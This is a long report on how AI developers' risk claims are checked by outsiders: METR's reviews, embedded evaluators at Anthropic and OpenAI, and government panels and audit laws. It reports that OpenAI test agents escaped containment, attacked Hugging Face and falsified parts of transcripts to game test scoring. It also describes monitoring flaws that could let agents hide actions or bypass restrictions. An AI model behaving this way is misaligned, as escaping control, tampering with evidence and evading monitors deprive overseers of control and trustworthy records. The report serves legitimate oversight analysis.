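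METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public cannot check it. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal (the passage appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

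Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing the causes of the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He also said that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions and that he agreed with many of them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern about competitors is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, and nobody outside the company and METR can judge whether each redaction was necessary.

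### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published an independent assessment of four developers together: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks using software tools.)

Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each developer, agreed with that developer on which confidential information could be made public, and then wrote the joint report.

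METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that agents in that period could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. In separate tests, METR staff have found weaknesses in developers' systems for monitoring agents.

None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. But METR's agreements gave the companies other protections:

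- A company could leave at any point before it approved the release of its confidential information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and left.
- A company could redact or anonymise its confidential information. METR mentioned this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details.

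METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies, that this had made it slower to object to redactions, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These omissions may have been harmless, since a careful reviewer might leave out such claims about any subject, but readers cannot check. One commenter on the summary argued that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need its evaluations.

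This resembles the position of the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who risked losing a client if they reported a violation. METR would lose the access it needs to do this work, but not a fee, because its standard policy is to take no payment for its assessments.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI investigated and invited outsiders to study the agents' behavior. Their reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's had 37 pages and the outsiders' had 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

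The outside team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI first invited them to its offices for two days at the end of July. They raised questions about how the company had put together the data it gave them, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second report to the company, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set during a third two-day visit.

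The extra visits improved *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Until the third visit, the team thought that a name appearing throughout the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent, one of the main organisers. The team took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its estimate, to analyse the data.

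The team had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. To read every transcript during six days on site, three people would each have had to read more than 70 very long documents a day. The team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also compromised the evidence by falsifying small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated.

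Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. These findings seem well supported because they rest on a large record of what the agents did. The agents' motives are harder to establish. The team thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated program would score their tests, rather than to steal the answers.

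OpenAI chose the inquiry's dates and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not check its claims. The team's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased others.

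OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and Wijk and colleagues made changes. Unlike the glyphosate panel that Monsanto paid for, they disclosed the company's involvement from the start. They also said that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators had influenced some of their decisions about the text, but they stood by their conclusions.

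A commenter on LessWrong, under a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes, by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

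### Control over the published text

| METR's work | What it examined | The developer's power over the text | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Full report, answers to questions, one interview | Review before publication | Nothing |
| Review on automated research, May 2026 | Report, confidential supplement, correspondence | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
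| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and confidential information from four companies | Redaction and silent exit, but no approval of the text | Some supporting details |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | Agents' messages and transcripts | Redaction | Some numbers and quotations |
| Review on misalignment, October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
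| Assessment of acceleration, November 2026 | Extensive internal data, interviews and polls | Redaction | Most of the most informative evidence |

The developers removed least from the reviews where METR had the least confidential material to reveal. METR had much better evidence for the November assessment than for the October review, but readers had less chance to check its reasoning. An unused veto is therefore weak evidence of openness, and heavy redaction does not mean that a reviewer saw too little.

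The vetoes could still have influenced what METR wrote, even though Anthropic never used them. METR was free to say publicly that the review published in May was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared. A company could leave the Frontier Risk Report silently, without the embarrassment of a publicly known withdrawal. METR has said it wants developers to be able to redact only confidential information, with no general veto.

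### What a second reviewer would add

The value of a second reviewer depends on which errors the two would share. By the formula for correlated errors, two reviewers provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones if their errors correlate at 0.8, and about as much as 1.7 if their errors correlate at 0.2.

A second reviewer would be most likely to catch the first one's oversights, as second screeners did in the trial of abstract screening. It is easy to miss something in a 186-page risk report, and a second team would probably ask different questions. METR found the problem with training pressure because it asked about it, and there may be other problems it did not think to ask about.

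Neither reviewer could easily tell if the developer gave a false answer or withheld a document from both of them. They would need a different kind of access, such as interviews with many more employees or permission to rerun experiments. Both would also have a reason to be gentle if they hoped the developer would invite them back.

The argument for a second reviewer is strongest when the evidence is like that in the November assessment. Readers could not see most of it, and METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations. If another team had examined the same data and also concluded that AI caused most of the acceleration, the public would have had some check on METR's judgement. Disagreement would have shown how far the conclusion depended on who interpreted the data.

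Anthropic's own staff and METR both reviewed the same material in the 2025 pilot, but their reviews were not independent, because METR received a draft of the staff review soon after starting its work. A second reviewer should reach a verdict before learning the first one's, as FDA's advisers have done since 2007. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and others to validate its key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, while METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour. Splitting the work this way covers more questions, but it does not show whether two experts would interpret the same evidence the same way.

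It also matters who appoints the second reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, may request an outside review of the risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A reviewer chosen by the trust would depend less on the goodwill of the managers whose case it was judging, although the trust is still part of Anthropic's structure.

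Developers can fairly object that every additional reviewer is another organisation that has to protect their secrets. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer could reduce this danger by having the second reviewer work on its premises, as OpenAI did with Wijk and colleagues.

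## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR usually reviewed Anthropic's risk reports from outside, using the documents and answers Anthropic supplied. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, with access close to an employee's. The industry calls them embedded evaluators.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators on 12 September in an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He wanted them to check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how models are trained and how the finished models behave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the passage and answers the title's question with an unqualified no. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching pledge the same day, according to thezvi.

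Both men promised access before anyone had agreed what it would include. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Each company chose its own evaluators, and by late November Anthropic had announced three and OpenAI four.

### The open letter on independence

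On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that embedded evaluators must be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
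- The evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

The letter had more than 200 signatories by October. They also wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access, and be protected from retaliation, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

The payment condition allows an ordinary fee. An evaluator paid the same amount whatever it finds would meet the wording, but may still be lenient with a client it hopes to keep, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat were. The ban on other business is stricter, and it happens to favour nonprofits such as METR over large consultancies. Evaluators helped to issue the letter, so some of its supporters had a stake in who gets this work, though that doesn't make the conditions unreasonable.

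### Accenture

The letter appeared on the day Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic, and it earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI. That is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition about other commercial business. Anthropic presents this background as an advantage because Accenture knows how organisations use AI in practice. That knowledge is probably useful, but Accenture may lose sales if its staff report that the models are unsafe.

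Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company said in the same announcement that this was not the best way to fund the work. In the long term, Anthropic wants the money to come from "pooled or government sources". According to The Straits Times, the company said it was paying Accenture itself because the work was important and urgent.

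Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, and the deal leaves it free to work for other developers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. It therefore depends on Anthropic less than a small evaluator with a single customer would. But its planned $1 billion investment makes it more dependent on AI developers as a group, since the money will be hard to recover unless they keep hiring it.

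### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic (2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.
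- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
- Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. METR is the only one so far.

The six METR evaluators have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the risk from misaligned models. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

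METR loses little by not seeing customer data and legal advice. Not seeing a model's architecture is a more serious gap, because some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and METR's views on sabotage have depended partly on whether staff can read that reasoning. Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR therefore has to persuade Anthropic that a detail matters before seeing it.

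METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can only require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms are better than those METR had for its reviews in May and October, when Anthropic held a veto but never used it.

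How much the terms protect METR depends on which categories of information count as commercially sensitive. Anthropic lists computing power and training as examples, and a reviewer needs much the same information to judge how fast AI is speeding up the company's research. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of that question. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended those redactions, said that the assessment began well before the embedded work and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat. The redactions therefore don't test the new terms, but they show how much Anthropic is willing to withhold on this subject.

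SecureBio has much weaker rights. Anthropic can easily justify some control over SecureBio's text, because a review of biological dangers could contain details that would help an attacker. But Anthropic could redact those details without a power of approval, which also lets it block conclusions. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic says it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company.

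Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. This may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic when Anthropic has the most control over what SecureBio writes.

### METR's funding and its ties to Anthropic

METR pays for the embedded work from its own funds. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

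According to The Straits Times, critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt that METR is independent because it has connections to people who work for Anthropic or invest in it. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. That is a good answer to a charge of taking Anthropic's money, but Sacks's objection was broader. METR's statement doesn't cover funding from Anthropic's investors or friendships between staff.

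In a disclosure that Gyges quotes, METR said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

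The companies have also given METR access to their models and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and bill for a model's use. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic says that an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets this standard on shares and payment, but does less well on operations, because it could not do this work if the developers stopped cooperating.

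The social ties could distort METR's verdicts in two ways. Friendship might make its staff gentler about Anthropic's conduct, and a shared outlook might make them readier to believe, as Anthropic's leaders do, that AI is becoming dangerous quickly. METR's public statement in May that Anthropic's report did not support its own conclusion gives some reassurance about the first. The second is harder to check from outside, and METR's reviews would not catch errors it shares with Anthropic, however many it did and whoever paid for them.

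OpenAI also chose METR as one of its evaluators, so any blind spot METR has could affect the scrutiny of both companies. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

### Trade secrets and control over publication

The companies asked for much more control than they later announced. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said they should have editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly softened its position towards some evaluators, and a week later it announced that it would have no veto over METR.

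Anthropic told Reuters that the claim did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its past evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Both companies worried that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. According to one of Reuters' sources, the measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Either measure would reduce leaks, but an employee is less likely to speak frankly to an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and a ban on working for two companies would make each evaluator more dependent on one of them.

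Anthropic chose to separate its six evaluators from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing. This lets METR work with several developers while limiting the spread of their secrets.

The companies have reason to worry about security, as METR's own two incidents in August showed. They also have a lot of money at stake. Scripps News reported that Anthropic was preparing in early November to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such offering ever. A damaging finding or a leaked trade secret could be very expensive at such a time.

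The hardest disputes are over facts that are both trade secrets and evidence of danger. The amount of computing power behind a model, for instance, would interest a competitor and also help an evaluator judge how quickly the next model might improve. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Even a developer who sincerely wants to protect secrets can remove the evidence that readers most need.

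On 14 October, the evaluator METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators describe the limits on their access and any redactions, according to NDTV. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A contract that rules out an explicit veto does not easily remove an evaluator's fear of not being invited back.

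### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside the biggest banks to spot dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic.

The main difference between bank examiners and METR is power. The law requires banks to admit examiners, banks cannot choose their own, and regulators can order a bank to change what it does. METR has only the access that Anthropic gives it. Gyges complained that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, but METR's right to publish still does not let it stop Anthropic from doing anything.

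METR is freer to publish than American bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are confidential. But a bank regulator can act on what its examiners find, while METR can only tell people, so a redaction that would hardly matter to a regulator could remove most of METR's influence.

Critics have also said the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Employee-level access brings a large volume of documents, and Krell expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with them. He still preferred the arrangement to nothing, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called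 it exactly the oversight people had been asking for.

Krell is probably right that six people cannot examine everything. The three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Norman Rasmussen's study of reactor accidents took 70 person-years, or nearly twelve years of work for a team of six. But the largest banks employ far more people than Anthropic and have more separate businesses to check, so the number of examiners at a bank is not a direct guide to what Anthropic needs.

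Rotating staff may matter as much as how many there are. Bank examiners who spend years at one bank can come to see things as its managers do, and rotation limits this. METR's team sits beside the people whose work it assesses, and some METR staff already know AI company employees socially. Rotation would help, but few people have the necessary skills.

### OpenAI's summer pilot

A small team can still find serious faults if it has a narrow task. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its AI agents. The two researchers could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used OpenAI computers that stayed on the premises.

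The external evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, get around security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in production, though METR and Redwood had not verified this.

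The pilot was more useful to OpenAI than to the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

### OpenAI's four agreements

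On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that it calls embedded assessors. In the table, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. The details come from OpenAI's announcement as quoted by thezvi and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

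| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records for that run |
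| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Selected models, the tests and relevant results, safety documents, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training, and help to fix problems | Model internals, examined with Goodfire's own software |

Apollo has the most detailed public terms. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The staff will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke them to try, that models have not tried to do so during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

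Apollo can study only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). This limit matters most for the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use. One attempt would disprove the claim, but finding none in the agreed records would support it only for the models and periods those records cover. Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess, which should help readers see what the study left out.

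OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because the information is technically difficult to supply. It can also redact some of the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. It has agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer pilot. But if a document is both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, Apollo would have trouble proving why OpenAI withheld it.

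Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from employees in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo has the logs for that week, it can check and report the failure. If the week falls outside the agreed period, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can publicly report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

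The rule has a fair purpose, since an employee can misremember or repeat a rumour, but it is unusually favourable to the company under review. IARC's working groups also ignore private claims they cannot check, but the makers of the chemicals they assess do not decide which claims count as confirmed.

Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders most need public results about those models, because they cannot test them themselves. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 on how test results affect decisions to release models. That could be the more valuable study, because even good tests are of little use if nobody acts on the results.

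METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreement over its scope.

Goodfire's arrangement looks least like an outside review. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. thezvi thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. The newsletter also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI could become a possible buyer again, and an evaluator should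 disclose that kind of interest.

### The agreements and Altman's pledge

These agreements fall well short of what Altman pledged. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Her count matches OpenAI's descriptions, in which the company promises only Apollo and Transluce researchers who can provide context. None of the assessors can read the messages OpenAI employees send one another on the company's internal Slack.

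Even Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. METR proposed private interviews to avoid this, because an employee with bad news about a manager may not want the company to know about the meeting.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to obtain company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

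That is probably true of the models and training records. The larger gap is in the assessors' assigned tasks. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check whether a company follows its own safety practices and to report incidents. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four agreements covers checking adherence to safety practices. OpenAI also declined, at least for now, to let METR study its incidents. The assessors will help establish whether particular models are misaligned and whether certain tests work, but a company could do well on both and still ignore the results when it wanted to release a product.

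OpenAI said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in late September. The Accord calls for independent evaluation without specifying how it should work, so the four agreements may well satisfy it, though they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised.

Anthropic has given evaluators deeper access than OpenAI has. METR's team at Anthropic can talk to staff as colleagues do and can examine the company's practices. OpenAI has let in more organisations, which could reduce the risk of relying on one team's judgement. But each of the four has a different task, so they will seldom check one another's interpretation of the same evidence.

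OpenAI also has legal reasons to be careful. ITPro reported that California sued the company in the week of the announcement, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An assessor's report on such incidents could become evidence in court.

### The three dismissed researchers

OpenAI's limits on conversations with staff became more contentious because it recently fired three safety researchers, all closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The newsletter takes no position on whether that justified firing them.

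The three describe OpenAI as already retreating from Altman's public commitment to employee-like access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that during his last week at the company he saw outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening given that commitment, and says nobody had a good answer. All three regard the November agreements as a step back from the commitment and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

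The charge of sharing information inappropriately could mean that an employee handed over a valuable trade secret, which would give the company a good reason to act. It could also mean telling an investigator that a set of records is incomplete, which may have been what the collaboration needed. METR and Redwood's investigators had to point out such gaps themselves before OpenAI filled them. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI treated the three fairly without knowing what they shared.

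Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make the new assessments less effective. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs over an outside collaboration has a strong reason to say little, even to an approved assessor. A short, explicit list of forbidden subjects would let OpenAI punish real leaks without frightening everyone else, and Anthropic's three closed categories are close to such a list.

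## AI panels and auditors set up by governments

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded evaluators and negotiated the terms with them. Governments have begun to take some of those decisions away from developers. They have appointed panels to summarise the science of AI, set up public institutes to test models, and passed laws on who may audit a developer and what the public gets to read.

### Three expert panels

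The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it. The second edition appeared in February 2026. The United Nations and the European Union have since set up their own panels.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
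| Size | More than 100 contributors | 40 members | Up to 60 members |
| Appointment | The chair leads the writers, and more than 30 countries and international bodies nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them for three years | The European Commission selects members for two years |
| Conflicts of interest | Independent experts write the report, and company staff may comment on drafts | Members disclose their interests, and at most two may share a nationality or employer | Members must be independent of all AI providers and publish their interests |
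| Mandate | Summarise research on risks and safeguards | Summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Advise the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models |
| Output | A periodic report without policy recommendations | A yearly report without policy prescriptions | Advice, and formal alerts about dangerous models |

The EU has the strictest conflict-of-interest rule of the three. It excludes anyone who works for a developer, and therefore many of the people who know the newest models best. The UN relies on disclosure, so a developer's employee could serve after declaring the job.

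When experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes their positions. One disputed hazard is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The 2026 edition judges that current systems are not capable enough to cause this, and reports that experts differ widely on whether later ones might. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough, given how severe it would be, to deserve attention now. The report could leave the question open, whereas an IARC working group with the same split would still have to choose a category.

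Leaving the question open is fair to both sides, but the report does not show how many experts hold each view, as the votes of the FDA's advisers do. Bengio has argued publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The National Academies would call that a bias and offset it by including people who disagree with him, as the report does.

The report can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five months after the 2026 edition appeared. Anyone relying on the February text was then missing some of the most relevant evidence in the dispute over loss of control, though the attack does not settle it. Bengio's team has published shorter updates between editions, which helps.

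### What the panels can see

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report rely on academic papers, developers' published safety documents and the results of outside tests, with no right to examine developers' internal models or files. For example, METR's November assessment of Anthropic is available to them only in redacted form. IARC's working groups also rely on public evidence, but they usually judge chemicals that researchers have studied for decades. An AI developer may use its most capable model internally for months before outsiders can study it. A large panel does little to solve this problem, because a mistake in the developer's documents could mislead most of the panel.

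The EU's panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and it can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so it has had little time to use them.

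### The UK AI Security Institute

A public testing institute can examine models directly. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It employs its own researchers and runs on public money, so it does not need fees from developers.

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compared government institutes, contractors, grant-funded groups and AI companies as designers of tests. They credited government institutes with independence, information security and access to classified information, which can matter for tests involving weapons. They also warned against exaggerating the need for secrecy, since much of the work on biological dangers requires no security clearance. The disadvantages they listed were that using government institutes costs the state a lot and does not boost private evaluators.

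Although the institute is publicly funded, British law does not oblige developers to give it access to unreleased models, so it tests them under voluntary agreements. Some developers were slow to cooperate at first. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

The institute therefore has a milder form of METR's problem. It would not directly lose its budget over a harsh report, but it could lose early access to the next model. The institute is not a regulator either, and it can't stop a release.

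The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also has an interest in the industry's success because it promotes AI in Britain. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services on the day it renamed the institute. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly combined promotion with regulation when it commissioned Rasmussen's study. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could require companies to provide access. A legal right of access would protect the institute from the developers, but not from ministers who want good relations with those companies.

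### Audit laws and the EU code

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the details. California passed two related laws in September. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

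The EU sets out its terms for outside evaluators in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. Developers can still use it to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU code |
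|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers use an outsider? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | Yes if they sign, with two exceptions |
| Who picks the outsider? | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, from registered auditors | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer may, at market rates | The developer may, at a reasonable rate | The definition of independence does not mention fees |
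| Barred ties | A financial interest on either side, or pay that depends on results | Operational or management dependence, or pay that depends on results | Any tie likely to impair independence, auditing one's own work, some recent employment | Financial, operational or management dependence |
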